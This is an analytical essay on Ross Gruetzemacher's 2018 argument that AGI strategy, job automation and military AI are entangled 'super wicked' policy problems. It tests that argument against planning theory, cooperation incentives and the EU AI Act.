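# Ross Gruetzemacher's case for treating AI strategy and policy as entangled super wicked problems

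## The 2018 paper and the idea of a wicked problem

In *Rethinking AI Strategy and Policy as Entangled Super Wicked Problems*, Ross Gruetzemacher (2018) argued that planning for artificial intelligence (AI) means facing several interlocked problems, each at least as hard to plan for as climate change. Policy scholars call such problems wicked because people cannot agree on how to state them, work on them has no natural end, and solutions can be better or worse but not true or false. Gruetzemacher put some AI problems in a harder category, the super wicked problem, and ranked the safe development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) above the rest. In the paper, AGI means a general system able to improve itself.

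Gruetzemacher was at Auburn University's Harbert College of Business when the paper appeared at the first Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, which the scholarly societies AAAI and ACM held in New Orleans on 1–3 February 2018. The programme guide from AAAI/ACM (2018) lists the paper as a poster on the second day and as a ten-minute talk, including questions, on the third, in a session on ethics and policy chaired by the philosopher Huw Price. The bibliographic record of the ACM proceedings lists only one page for the paper, page 122, but the full text is on the conference website. Gruetzemacher calls the work a "preliminary analysis" in the abstract and "merely an introduction" in the conclusion, which seems fair. The paper contains no new data. It argues by comparison and relies mostly on a literature about planning that is much older than the debate over AI.

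### Tame and wicked problems

The design theorist Horst Rittel was already speaking of wicked problems in the 1960s, and the philosopher C. West Churchman put the term into print in 1967. "Wicked" refers to the mischievous way these problems resist being tamed. Rittel and the city planner Melvin Webber gave the idea its standard form in 1973, in "Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning". They wrote amid disappointment with the American programmes of the late 1960s against poverty, bad housing and unemployment in the cities. Brian Head (2008), in *Wicked Problems in Public Policy*, recalls that critics thought these programmes almost bound to fail because they demanded more information, clearer goals and closer coordination than any government could manage. Rittel and Webber went further and argued that even perfect information would not have been enough, because the groups that make up a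 modern society hold different values and will not agree on what the problem is.

They contrasted wicked problems with tame ones. A tame problem is one that people can state clearly and whose solution they can check, as in mathematics or most engineering. A tame problem can still be hard. A proof may take decades to find, but other mathematicians can then verify it.

How strong a bridge must be to carry a given load is a tame problem, and engineers have methods for solving it. Deciding whether and where to build a new freeway to relieve a city's congestion is a wicked problem. Head, who uses the freeway as an example, notes that the project needs engineering specifications and cost controls, but that a wide range of people will dispute its goals and methods, and technical experts cannot settle those disputes for them.

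Rittel and Webber listed ten properties of wicked problems, and the freeway case has all of them. Four concern how the problem is stated. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation. The congestion may come from too little road, too many cars, or housing that is too far from people's jobs. Each explanation implies its own remedy (more lanes, a toll, different zoning), so whoever chooses the explanation has largely chosen the policy. Every wicked problem is also a symptom of another. Long commutes may reflect house prices in the city centre, which have causes of their own. Each case is also essentially unique. Planners can study another city's ring road, but they cannot know in advance whether the similarities matter more than the differences.

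Four more properties concern solutions. The problem has no definite end point, so work on a city's traffic usually stops when planners run out of money or patience. The possible solutions cannot all be listed, because someone can always propose a tram, a tunnel, staggered office hours or something new. A commuter may think a new road is good while the owner of a bypassed shop thinks it is bad, and no measurement can prove either of them wrong. A solution also cannot be tested immediately, because traffic may thin out in the first year and thicken again by the tenth, after people have moved to new suburbs along the route.

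The remaining two properties concern the consequences of error. A freeway is a "one-shot operation" because the city cannot build it, look at the results and then put the demolished streets back, so it has little chance to learn by trial and error. Rittel and Webber therefore held that the planner has no right to be wrong. A scientist whose hypothesis fails has still learned something and won't be blamed by colleagues, whereas a planner answers to the people who must live with the failure. Gruetzemacher thought this property important enough to close the paper with it.

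Gruetzemacher follows the management scholar John Camillus in treating the ten properties as aids to judgement. They cannot establish objectively that a problem is wicked, so it would be a mistake to use them as a checklist. Camillus had drawn up a shorter list for business strategy, in which a problem is wicked if it involves many stakeholders with different priorities, has tangled causes, changes with every attempt to address it, has no precedent, and offers no sign of the right answer. Both lists are loose, and Rittel and Webber thought that most major questions of public policy were wicked. A planner cannot work out what to do from such a broad term alone, and Head doubted that labelling a problem wicked would readily help anyone to solve it.

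### Complexity, uncertainty and divergence

Head proposed rating problems on three factors: the complexity of a problem's parts and their interdependencies, uncertainty about risks and the consequences of acting, and divergence in people's values, viewpoints and strategic aims. Each can be low, moderate or high, and he calls a problem wicked when it rates high on all three.

A fairly manageable problem can have any one of these factors. A regional economy is complex and hard to model, yet economists can study it with ordinary scientific methods. A new electronic information system may be both complex and uncertain, but once the owner and a few main clients agree on its scope, everyone is content to leave it to the technicians. Uncertainty can even unite people, as when fear of a foreign attack produces wide support for strong government action although the chance of an attack is low. Disagreement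 alone does not make a problem wicked. Head considers a problem wicked when serious disagreement is combined with complexity and uncertainty, because each then makes the others harder to reduce. A problem's ratings on the three factors can also change as old political settlements break down or new issues attract attention. Head still uses this scheme in *After half a century of 'wicked' policy problems* (LSE Impact of Social Sciences Blog, 2022), where he contrasts big problems that combine the three factors with technical issues, which governments can settle quickly where the evidence is agreed and values hardly conflict.

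Gruetzemacher considered Rittel and Webber's list, Camillus's list, and Head's factors, and found Head's factors the simplest and most interesting for AI. Of these, Gruetzemacher stresses uncertainty, above all about how soon the relevant technologies will arrive.

Head also warns that if wickedness has no single root cause, no single approach to it can be the best, and that people's explanations of the cause tend to assume the solution they favour. Someone who blames the climate dispute on gaps in scientific knowledge has already decided in favour of more research, while someone who blames it on conflicting viewpoints has decided in favour of mediation. The same caution applies to Gruetzemacher's proposal. To describe AI strategy as a wicked problem is to choose an explanation of why it is hard, and the scholars who developed that explanation mostly recommend organised discussion among stakeholders.

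### Problems that come as a system

Complexity in Head's sense includes the links between problems, and the word "entangled" in Gruetzemacher's title refers to these links. Two problems are entangled when the course of one changes the other, so that nobody can settle them separately. Gruetzemacher turned for this idea to Russell Ackoff, an American pioneer of operations research (the use of mathematical analysis in management) who had come to think the field too narrow and technical. Ackoff had written a doctoral dissertation jointly with Churchman, and their ideas are closely related.

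In 1974 Ackoff called a system of interacting problems a "mess", because "no problem ever exists in complete isolation". His main example, according to Magnus Ramage and Karen Shipp's *Russell Ackoff* (2020), was city life, where health, crime, education, transport and racial tension all affect one another. Ackoff held that a city could improve them only by treating them together, and that handing each one to its own specialists could leave the whole worse. The performance of a system depends on how its parts fit together, and improving one part can spoil the fit. Ackoff liked to compare this to putting a Rolls-Royce engine into a Hyundai, which may then not run at all, although the new engine is better than the old one.

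Ackoff's claim is strongest where the links between problems are strong, but it doesn't imply that every policy problem must wait for a comprehensive plan. Head reports that politicians prefer visible, partial measures, such as a road or some extra nurses, to comprehensive schemes. Head grants that this can be a useful way of coping but warns that it may deliver little in the longer term. How much a planner loses by taking problems one at a time therefore depends on the case, and anyone who says that a set of problems is entangled needs to show how they are linked.

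### The four qualities of a super wicked problem

Four political scientists and environmental policy scholars, Kelly Levin, Benjamin Cashore, Steven Bernstein and Graeme Auld, introduced the term "super wicked" in a 2007 conference paper in Chicago. They set it out at length in *Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems* (2012), in *Policy Sciences*, the journal that had published Rittel and Webber. They considered the original idea too loose, because "wicked" arguably describes most policy problems and so cannot explain why climate change has been so much harder to deal with than, say, health care. They therefore added four qualities, with climate change as the model case.

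The first is that time is running out. In ordinary politics, the losers of a debate can try again later. Campaigners for universal health care in the United States failed in 1993, but the issue came back under President Obama with a different result. In climate policy, a later attempt starts from a worse position, because greenhouse gases keep accumulating while the parties argue. Some estimates in 2006 gave the world about ten years to bring emissions to their peak. Yet the 2011 Durban negotiations produced a roadmap under which a legally binding agreement might not take force until 2020, after the date by which scientists thought emissions had to peak.

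Another quality is that the people trying to end the problem are also causing it. With climate change, everyone who campaigns for lower emissions also produces some. Levin and colleagues cite figures for the United States, where homes generated roughly 17 per cent of carbon dioxide emissions and passenger vehicles another 20 per cent. People can buy efficient cars or cleaner electricity, but much of daily life will still produce emissions.

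There is also no central authority that controls all the choices that determine the climate, so a response requires coordination among countries, between economic sectors and at several levels within each country. Even a strong global treaty would leave much of the work to separate programmes. Carbon markets had developed separately, with one system across the European Union and others among groups of American states and Canadian provinces.

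Finally, decision makers discount the future too steeply. Levin and colleagues call this irrational discounting, and Gruetzemacher uses the economists' term "hyperbolic discounting". Discounting means giving a benefit less weight the later it comes. With a constant discount rate, each day of delay reduces the value by the same proportion. With hyperbolic discounting, the first days of delay reduce it by a much larger proportion than later ones. In one common formula, a reward after *t* days is worth 1/(1 + *kt*) of its immediate value, where *k* measures impatience. If *k* is 1, a cigarette tomorrow is worth half as much as a cigarette now, while a cigarette in 366 days is worth 99.7 per cent as much as one in 365. A smoker therefore finds it easy to plan to resist a year ahead, but gives in when the day arrives. The remedy is to act before the temptation is near. A smoker who expects a craving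 on Thursday can pay a friend on Monday to hide the cigarettes.

Levin and colleagues see the same pattern in governments that do little now, promise to cut emissions later, and then find the cuts just as unwelcome when the time comes. But comparing a government to a smoker is an analogy, and what looks like impatience may have another cause. A government that expects other countries not to cut their emissions has a reason to wait even if it cares very much about the future. Levin and colleagues partly allow for this, since they describe the steep discounting as partly a result of the other three qualities.

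These additions shift attention from the problem to the people trying to deal with it. Time pressure in the climate case comes from nature, but the shared guilt, the lack of a central authority and the short-term thinking come from people and their institutions. Levin and colleagues therefore looked for policies that would bind governments in advance, as the smoker's friend does. They proposed designing these policies through applied forward reasoning, which means working out what later developments a policy would set off.

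Gruetzemacher asked in 2018 whether methods of this kind, along with those management scholars had devised for ordinary wicked problems, could guide AI strategy. The year before, AI policy researcher Carrick Flynn had argued that the questions about AGI were still so tangled that most newcomers should build skills and wait. Gruetzemacher hoped the older literature could help untangle those questions. This would work only if AI problems resembled climate change in the ways that matter, and Gruetzemacher tried to show that they do by sorting them into three classes and testing the harder ones against the four qualities.

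## Deciding whether an AI policy problem is super wicked

Gruetzemacher's argument is in effect a four-step procedure. An analyst picks an AI policy problem, tests it against the four qualities, traces its links to other problems, and assigns it to one of three classes. The paper begins with the classes, but the reasoning is easier to check if they come last.

Class 1 contains only AGI strategy. Class 2 contains other super wicked problems entangled with it. Gruetzemacher worked through two of them, job losses from automation and the militarisation of AI. Both concern "narrow" AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks. Class 3 contains ordinary wicked problems, such as algorithmic accountability (making organisations answer for the decisions they hand over to software) and the automation of healthcare. Gruetzemacher set these aside because their effects on humanity's future seemed small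 compared with those of the other two classes. AGI strategy seemed to combine so many difficulties that Gruetzemacher considered calling it "super, super wicked", but added that the label, and perhaps the distinction, did not matter much.

### Testing three problems against the four qualities

Levin and colleagues had climate change in mind when they named the four qualities, so anyone who applies them elsewhere must decide what counts as having one. Gruetzemacher gave a brief reason in each case but did not say how strong a reason had to be. These were the reasons in 2018:

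| Quality | AGI strategy | Job losses from automation | Military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time is running out | Most surveyed experts expect AGI within 100 years, though the date is very uncertain | 47 per cent of US jobs are at high risk of automation over two decades | The US military already uses autonomous drones and is spending billions on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons |
| There is no central authority | No intergovernmental body works on safe AGI, and existing groups coordinate poorly | No intergovernmental body deals specifically with mass automation, and few economic incentives could slow it | No intergovernmental body focuses on military AI, though a UN forum discusses it |
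| Those seeking to end the problem also cause it | Spending on AI products helps to pay for further development | Regulation would only hurt national economies, so governments can only manage the problem | States want to perfect the technology before they accept limits on it |
| Decision makers discount the future too steeply | Precursors of AGI will improve people's lives, so people are unlikely to delay them | Consumers and politicians choose short-term gains | Policymakers pursue short-term and long-term strategic gains instead of weighing long-term utility |

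Some of these reasons are much better than others. In climate policy, time is running out because each failed attempt makes the next one harder. AGI could be an extreme case, since a system that improved itself beyond human control might allow no further attempt. But a survey in which most experts expect AGI within a century is weak evidence of urgency.

Later evidence is stronger. In *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024), Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues reviewed research up to January 2023 for AI2050, a programme funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt. They report that the computation behind leading systems grew about ten-billion-fold between 2010 and 2020, and that new systems often beat new benchmarks within months. They expected many of their own statements about AI's limits to be wrong within a year or two.

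The Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47 per cent of jobs are in occupations that computers could largely take over, which is different from the share of people who will lose their jobs. A government that acts late can still pay for retraining or raise benefits. That does not give laid-off workers back the years they lost, but the next attempt at a policy need not start from a worse position, whereas with emissions it does. Delay does more harm with weapons because armed forces build their plans around what they have. Late action is still possible, though, as when governments agreed to ban chemical weapons in 1993, decades after armies had used them on a large scale.

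The lack of a central authority is easier to establish for AGI. In *Position*, a paper on AI and planetary problems, Pérez-Ortiz (2026) finds that AI development is still fragmented across sectors and jurisdictions, and says that international efforts, including the UN's, offer limited guidance on research priorities and acceptable trade-offs. Military AI is similar. The UN forum that Gruetzemacher mentions, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, works by consensus, so one government can block a rule. Job automation is different. The technology crosses borders, but national governments mostly control taxes, unemployment insurance and labour law, so they have considerable power over what happens to people who lose their work.

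The argument for self-causation in AGI closely follows the climate case. A driver who wants lower emissions still burns petrol, and someone who worries about AGI may still pay for AI products. One customer contributes very little, so a better example is a company that studies AI safety while building more capable systems, both on a large scale. Leech and colleagues judged that the best-resourced areas of AI work were raising capabilities and finding valuable uses for them, which they call "the accelerator pedal". With weapons, the overlap between those causing the problem and those trying to solve it is almost complete, since the states that would have to agree on limits include the ones developing the technology.

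In the jobs case, Gruetzemacher's reason is that regulation puts a country at a disadvantage. If so, that explains why governments fail to act, but the disadvantage follows from the lack of a central authority. It does not show that the people seeking to end the problem are also causing it. A better argument would be that workers who fear automation also buy the cheaper goods it produces.

Discounting is the hardest of the four to show. People who prefer better medicine now to a safer AGI later may simply value present benefits highly, or doubt the danger. Hyperbolic discounting is more specific, because it means that people find a plan attractive from a distance but abandon it when the time comes. A developer would fit this pattern if it promised to stop at a certain level of danger, then weakened the promise as its systems approached that level, though an analyst would still have to rule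 out pressure from competitors. The military entry hardly describes discounting, since it has policymakers seeking long-term strategic benefits as well as short-term ones. A government that arms itself because it fears a rival's lasting advantage is thinking about the future, even if it does so badly.

There is therefore a good case that AGI strategy has three of the qualities, and it plausibly has the fourth. Military AI also has three, but it is doubtful whether it involves discounting. Job automation fits only loosely, and an analyst could reasonably move it to class 3 even if it affects hundreds of millions of people.

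### Choosing a desirable future

Gruetzemacher suggests that class 2 has more members and gives one example, deciding what outcome AGI should bring about. People's ideas of the best future are subjective, and no single answer will suit all of humanity. Developers might avoid the question by building a system that does not need an explicit answer, but this probably depends on which design reaches AGI first. Gruetzemacher concludes that choosing a future is "arguably" a separate super wicked problem.

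The paper does not test this problem against the four qualities, and the problem fits them poorly. Nobody has the authority to choose for everyone, which is one of the qualities. But people have argued about the good life for thousands of years without a deadline, and the only deadline now comes from AGI. It is also hard to see how people who try to settle the question make it worse, as environmental campaigners do by adding to emissions.

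It does look like an ordinary wicked problem. Leech and colleagues give the example of technology that helps informed voters control AI. People who favour democracy would call it progress, while those who want surveillance to protect a ruling elite would seek very different breakthroughs. Because the disagreement is about values, it would remain even if both sides agreed on every fact about the technology.

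### Tracing the links

To show entanglement, Gruetzemacher describes how the class 2 problems could change the course of AGI. Military research could produce tiny, hard-to-detect drones that spies could use to disrupt AI projects or steal sensitive material. A footnote adds cyberweapons and self-replicating software agents, which seem a more likely route because a thief can copy files remotely. The other example is mass unemployment. Voters who lose their jobs might elect a populist government, which might then oppose AI safety policy, abandon agreements that its predecessors had ratified, or nationalise AGI development.

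This second chain is easier to compare with events. Gruetzemacher cites work by Frey and two colleagues suggesting a link between job automation and the 2016 US presidential election result. President Trump later reversed AI policy in roughly the way Gruetzemacher feared. In January 2025, on the first day of his second term, he revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government.

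The case shows that a change of government can quickly undo AI safety policy, but not that job losses caused the change of government. The entanglement of these two problems depends on that link. Voters in 2024 had many concerns besides automation, and the administration objected that existing AI policies held back innovation.

Pérez-Ortiz proposes a more careful way to trace such links, called system mapping. Before deploying an AI system, its designers write down who and what it will affect, how those affected are likely to respond, and how these responses will feed back into the original problem. In one example, conservationists use AI to detect poachers and plan ranger patrols. Better detection may lead poachers to move elsewhere or become more violent. Cameras also record local people, who may stop cooperating with rangers, and long-term conservation depends on that cooperation. Researchers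 can look for evidence of each step separately.

The same method would improve Gruetzemacher's account, which has little on how strong its links are and mostly traces them from the narrower problems to AGI. Links in the other direction also matter. A self-improving general system would presumably transform both work and war, so a labour policy designed for gradual automation might become useless. Policies could also conflict. A country that slowed automation to protect jobs might fall behind in military AI, while one that sped up AI research for defence would leave less time to make AGI safe. In such cases, an analyst who studies one problem and assumes the others won't change could recommend the wrong policy. That risk is a fair practical test of whether problems are entangled.

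### Stakes and structure

Gruetzemacher describes class 3 problems as more manageable and merely wicked, and leaves them out of his discussion because their potential impact is smaller. The paper does not test any of them against the four qualities. Testing them is worthwhile because the qualities describe a problem's structure, and a problem can have enormous stakes without having all four. An asteroid on course for Earth would threaten everyone, and time would be running out, but the people trying to deflect it would not be causing the problem.

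Algorithmic accountability shows how the boundary works without considering stakes. Leech and colleagues note reports that systems used to judge people for credit, employment and release from prison reproduce existing racial biases. When a private company or a secretive agency runs the system, the people affected may struggle to find out the reasons for a decision. They may also find that no one accepts responsibility and that they have no one to appeal to.

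This problem is serious, but it has the four qualities only in part. Delay harms the people the software misjudges, and organisations may come to depend on a faulty system, but a lender can usually replace its software later. Legislatures and courts provide a central authority for much of the problem, because they can impose rules on lenders and prisons within their borders, as the European Union has begun to do with its AI Act. Governments that write the rules also buy the software, so they partly cause the problem they are trying to solve. People also discount future harm to some extent, because the savings arrive at once while the errors come to light slowly.

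The result supports Gruetzemacher's judgement that algorithmic accountability is an ordinary wicked problem. It also means that class 3 problems are not necessarily more important than others. A government might sensibly put more effort into biased software that is doing harm today than into a super wicked problem it can do little about.

Class 1 is harder to defend as a separate category. Gruetzemacher ranks AGI strategy first because AGI could transform society more than anything else and because the other problems bear on it. These are good reasons to give it priority, but they don't make it a different kind of problem, since it has no qualities that class 2 problems lack.

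### Cooperation on ozone, climate and AI

Gruetzemacher writes that history offers no examples of large-scale global cooperation, with climate policy perhaps the closest. This is wrong, and it affects how hopeless the lack of a central authority looks. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Every UN member has since ratified it, and countries have almost entirely phased out the chemicals it originally covered.

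The ozone problem was easier in some respects. Fairly few companies made the chemicals, and they could develop substitutes. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. AI has no comparable substitute, since a less capable system does not do the same job. But Leech and colleagues point out that high initial costs and economies of scale could leave AI in the hands of a few well-funded organisations. They present this as a danger to competition, though it would also reduce the number of parties to an agreement.

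Gruetzemacher also claims that everyone gains from cooperation on climate change, but that this is not true of AI. Even when every country gains from cooperating, each can gain more by leaving the effort to others. Suppose there are ten countries, and cutting emissions costs a country 5 units but gives each of the ten, including itself, a benefit of 1. If all of them cut, each receives 10 and pays 5, for a net gain of 5. If none does, each gets nothing. But a country that refuses while the other nine cut receives 9 and pays nothing. Economists call this free-riding, and it is a large part of why climate agreements are hard to reach and keep. Real countries also differ, and an oil exporter may lose even from an agreement that everyone honours.

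AI may still be harder than climate change, because a developer in the lead might prefer a race to any agreement. Suppose the developer has an even chance of winning a prize worth 100, and an agreement to share the benefits would give it 40 for certain. Racing is worth 50 on average, so it races. If racing also carries a 30 per cent chance of a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing, its value falls to 35 and the agreement becomes the better choice. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how heavily incentives to cooperate on AGI depend on how dangerous the parties believe a race to be. Part of the difference between climate and AI is therefore a disagreement about risk, which evidence could change, though Gruetzemacher treats the difference as fixed.

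### Whether wickedness is a useful category

Leech and colleagues examine the ten "hard problems" that AI2050 wants researchers to solve by 2050 and conclude that suitably realistic and precise versions are not wicked. They advise separating questions of fact from questions of value. Once people agree on how to score the possible outcomes, a mostly factual problem should have a solution close to the best available. For example, researchers can use objective criteria to test whether they have overcome the technical limits of current AI.

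They concede that problems directly involving human values are better candidates for wickedness. Their examples include aligning AI systems with human goals, handling AI's geopolitical effects, and governing the technology. These cover much of what Gruetzemacher meant by AGI strategy and military AI, so the two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. They do not list economic disruption, which is consistent with the doubts about job automation above.

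Making a problem precise may replace it with a different problem instead of solving it. Rittel and Webber held that formulating a wicked problem largely determines its answer. If researchers define AI alignment as obeying the user, they can measure progress, but they have already decided whose wishes count. Newman and Head argue in *Wicked tendencies in policy problems* (2017) that any policy problem can show wicked tendencies, however much scientific information decision makers have. They examined climate change, genetically modified foods and hydraulic fracturing, where scientific knowledge is central to the debate. Precise sub-problems are still worth solving, as long as nobody mistakes their solutions for a solution to the whole problem.

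Other critics doubt that any problems strictly fit the category. Peters and Tarpey surveyed policy experts for *Are wicked problems really so wicked?* and found that the experts saw few policy problems, if any, as having all the attributes of a wicked problem. An earlier pilot asked experts in politics and government to rate from 1 to 7 how wicked, or at least how hard to manage, they found environmental problems, social policy problems and policy-making in general. The ratings were around 4.5, and the experts found environmental problems no harder than social policy. These ratings fit poorly with a theory that takes climate change as its model, although opinions about difficulty are only indirect evidence of how a problem is structured. Peters and Tarpey still think the individual attributes can help people understand problems and design solutions.

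In *Problematizing ‘wickedness’* (2018), Turnbull and Hoppe reject the concept of wickedness altogether. They argue that a problem is hard mainly because of the political distance between the people who deal with it, meaning their differences in ideas, interests, institutions and practices. A problem becomes highly intractable only when these people openly maintain wide distances and so cannot reach even partial answers. Someone applying this view to military AI would focus on the governments negotiating over autonomous weapons rather than on the nature of the weapons. Governments too far apart to agree on a ban might still agree on a narrower question, such as keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons.

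*The wicked, wicked problems*, an essay from the Institute for Futures Studies, adds that the concept rests on an outdated pessimism about the social sciences. It accepts that simple rules and templates cannot easily solve complex problems, but argues that Rittel and Webber's legacy has made it harder to see how to solve them.

In *Managing pandemics as super wicked problems*, a comparison of climate change and COVID-19, the group behind the four qualities accepts that the original ten properties are too broad. But it says its own four pick out a narrow range of especially damaging problems for which familiar tools such as cost–benefit analysis are a poor fit. This answers the complaint about breadth and helps Gruetzemacher, whose stronger claims rest on the four qualities rather than the ten properties. But the group derived the qualities from a single case, climate change, so the list may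 include features that matter only there and leave out features that matter more for AI, such as secrecy among competing developers.

Treating wickedness as a matter of degree avoids some of these difficulties. Pérez-Ortiz adapts an older scheme that rates problems by how well people understand the causes and how far they agree on goals. Orienting a wind farm's turbines to produce the most energy rates high on both, so standard methods are enough. When AI cameras are used against poachers, the causes are fairly clear but people dispute the goals. Most people share the goal of restoring coral reefs, but nobody can predict how the ecosystem will respond. AI-driven farming involves both disputed goals and poorly understood causes, and its ties to food supply, land ownership and trade add to these difficulties.

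Pérez-Ortiz designed this scheme for AI systems used on environmental problems, but it suits AI policy too. Algorithmic accountability would sit near the poaching cameras, because investigators can often find out how a system treats different groups, but people still dispute what fairness requires. AGI strategy would sit with AI-driven farming, at the difficult end of both scales. Placing a problem this way helps a planner decide whether to start with research or negotiation. But the scheme does not account for deadlines, so the planner still needs the test of whether a failed attempt leaves the next one worse off.

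## What to do about a super wicked problem, and who should work on it

A planner who faces several entangled problems has to decide how much effort each one deserves. Gruetzemacher takes a method for this from Russell Ackoff's later work. In 1978 Ackoff described problem solving as a set of decisions about what the planner wants, what the planner can and cannot control, and how these affect one another. Planners solve a problem by finding the choices that give the best outcome, resolve it by finding choices that are good enough, and dissolve it by changing the situation so that the choice no longer matters.

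Suppose a regulator wants to catch as many known kinds of fault in an AI model as possible on a fixed testing budget. It can solve the problem of how to divide the budget among the available tests, because the aim is clear and the faults can be counted. The European Union resolved the problem of deciding which general-purpose models needed extra safety rules. Its AI Act presumes that a model needs them if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Computation is a crude guide to danger, but it is easy to measure and picks out the largest models. A bank that cannot explain its complicated credit model can dissolve the problem by switching to a short points table that applicants can read.

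Gruetzemacher advises planners to accept a good-enough outcome where they can and save their resources for the problems that most affect the others. This is sensible, but it fits awkwardly with the theory behind the paper. Levin and colleagues note that the models Rittel and Webber were challenging included "satisficing", which means settling for good enough. Somebody has to decide what counts as good enough, and in a wicked problem people disagree about that. A 5 per cent error rate in welfare software may satisfy a ministry but not a family that wrongly loses its income. Planners would also have to trace the links between problems first to know which ones affect the others most.

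### Mapping a disagreement

Organised communication was a common theme in the management literature that Gruetzemacher reviewed. Camillus recommended involving more stakeholders, holding retreats and keeping a record of opinions. Jeff Conklin blamed much of the difficulty on fragmentation among the people working on a project, and proposed dialogue mapping in a 2006 book.

In dialogue mapping, a group talks in front of a shared screen while a facilitator draws a map of the conversation. The notation comes from work Rittel did with Werner Kunz around 1970. The facilitator starts by writing down a question, such as what a company should do with a model that is very good at finding software flaws. One person suggests releasing it, and another suggests giving access only to firms that maintain important software. The facilitator links both ideas to the question and links each argument to the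 idea it supports or opposes, checking the wording with the speaker. If someone asks who would choose the firms, that becomes a new question with its own branch. When people repeat themselves, the facilitator can show them that their point is already on the map. If the group reaches a decision, the map also shows which ideas the group rejected and why.

The method suits wicked problems because a group can start without agreeing on what the problem is and can change the question as it goes. But the group must still judge for itself how much weight an argument deserves, and the method cannot make a government give up an advantage it fully understands.

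Gruetzemacher wanted a digital platform for "meta-dialogue mapping" that would be open to all stakeholders, which a footnote defines as all of humanity. It might be run by the Partnership on AI, which brings together companies and non-profits, or by an intergovernmental body like the IPCC, the climate panel. Gruetzemacher does not explain how the platform would work, and the technique would be hard to scale up. A facilitator can ask eight people whether the map records their views fairly. With millions of contributors, someone would have to merge similar points and decide which question goes at the top, which would give them a lot of power over the result.

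Gruetzemacher relied on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2017 analysis of openness in AI development to decide what people should share. Bostrom favoured openness about methods of controlling AI and about risk analysis, as long as developers withheld sensitive details, and generally welcomed openness about values, goals and governance. He was more worried about sharing source code and scientific results, which could intensify a race and leave the leading developer less time for safety work. The platform should therefore let people discuss AI without sharing the means to build it. Some material would be hard to classify, because an analysis of how a model could help an attacker might also help the attacker. People who could not see the withheld parts would also have to trust whoever removed them.

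In more recent work, Brian Head supports the general advice but expects less of it. In extracts published in *A new book on wicked problems by Professor Brian Head* (2022), he often prefers inclusive processes to ideological solutions imposed by governments, but warns that "information alone cannot transform complex problems into simple solutions".

### How early decisions shape later ones

A group that agrees on a policy still has to make it last. Levin and colleagues designed applied forward reasoning for this purpose, basing it on research into path dependency, the way earlier decisions narrow or steer later ones. Gruetzemacher sums up path dependency as "history matters". The social scientist Scott Page objects to that usage in *Path Dependence* (2006) because the phrase is too broad to explain much.

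Page found four causes of path dependency in the literature. A common form for reporting AI accidents could involve all of them:

- **Increasing returns:** a choice brings greater benefits the more often people make it. Each company that adopts the form adds reports that investigators can compare with the rest.
- **Self-reinforcement:** a choice creates forces or institutions that help to sustain it. A government might set up an office to read the reports, and its staff would have a reason to defend the system.
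- **Positive feedback:** one person's choice gives a bonus to others who make the same choice. A company might write software for filling in the form and share it with other users.
- **Lock-in:** so many people have made a choice that it becomes better than any alternative. A company might design a better form but keep using the common one because everyone else does.

Page shows that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for path dependency, and that constraints often matter more. During the Second World War, for example, wage controls stopped American employers from raising pay but let them improve benefits, so many competed for workers by offering health cover. Workers came to expect it, and the health system grew to serve firms rather than individuals, which made other arrangements harder to introduce.

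An early decision can also affect the next step without affecting where things end up. Suppose an urn starts with one maroon ball and one brown ball, and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random, returns it, and adds another of the same colour. If the first ball is brown, the chance of drawing brown next rises from a half to two-thirds, and early luck can leave the urn mostly brown permanently. If they instead add a ball of the opposite colour each time, drawing brown first cuts the chance of drawing brown next to one-third, but the urn still approaches an even mix in the long run.

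This distinction matters for early mistakes in AI policy. An arms race may resemble the first urn, because each side's purchases give the other a reason to buy more. A clumsy reporting rule that officials keep correcting is closer to the second.

Researchers have mostly used path dependency to explain the past, often to show how societies got stuck with something inefficient. Levin and colleagues use it to plan ahead. They look for policies that could start a process in favour of low-carbon energy similar to the one by which past policies and technologies made the world dependent on fossil fuels. They distrust "big bang" policies that require everyone to change at once, because such policies usually attract too little support, and those that pass can shock people into resisting them. A smaller policy may do more if it gathers strength over time. The political scientist Paul Pierson had given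 a reason to expect this in *Increasing returns, path dependence, and the study of politics* (2000), where he argued that small or chance events can have large consequences and that some courses of action become almost impossible to reverse.

Levin and colleagues therefore ask what would make a proposed policy hard to reverse from the start, what would strengthen support for it over time, and what would extend that support to more people.

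### Applying the questions to the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Since August 2025, their providers have had to document new models, publish a summary of the training data, and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market, and fining providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

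The Act is fairly hard to reverse, because the Commission would have to propose a repeal and both the European Parliament and the national governments in the Council would have to agree. But its enforcement is easier to weaken than its text, because the Commission can investigate fewer companies or ask for smaller changes. The rules also arrived in stages, so the Act did not quite change everything all at once.

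Support could grow as companies invest in compliance. A provider that has already paid for testing and documentation would save less if the rules were repealed, and may want its competitors to bear the same costs. The Commission's AI Office and outside testing firms also have reasons to keep the system going. But opposition could grow instead, because the costs fall on a few wealthy companies that can lobby against the rules, while the public may never notice an accident that the rules prevented. In early December 2026, the enforcement powers were only four months old, so it is too soon to tell whether support or opposition will grow.

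The rules can spread because they apply to any provider that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. A company that has tested a model for Europe can reuse much of that work elsewhere, which makes similar laws in other countries cheaper to comply with. As developers use more computation, more models cross the computation threshold and come under the rules without any new vote. Forward reasoning should also include unwelcome effects. A company might keep a model out of Europe or train it just below the threshold, and developers might use more efficient methods to build dangerous models with less computation. The Act lets the Commission adjust the threshold without a new law.

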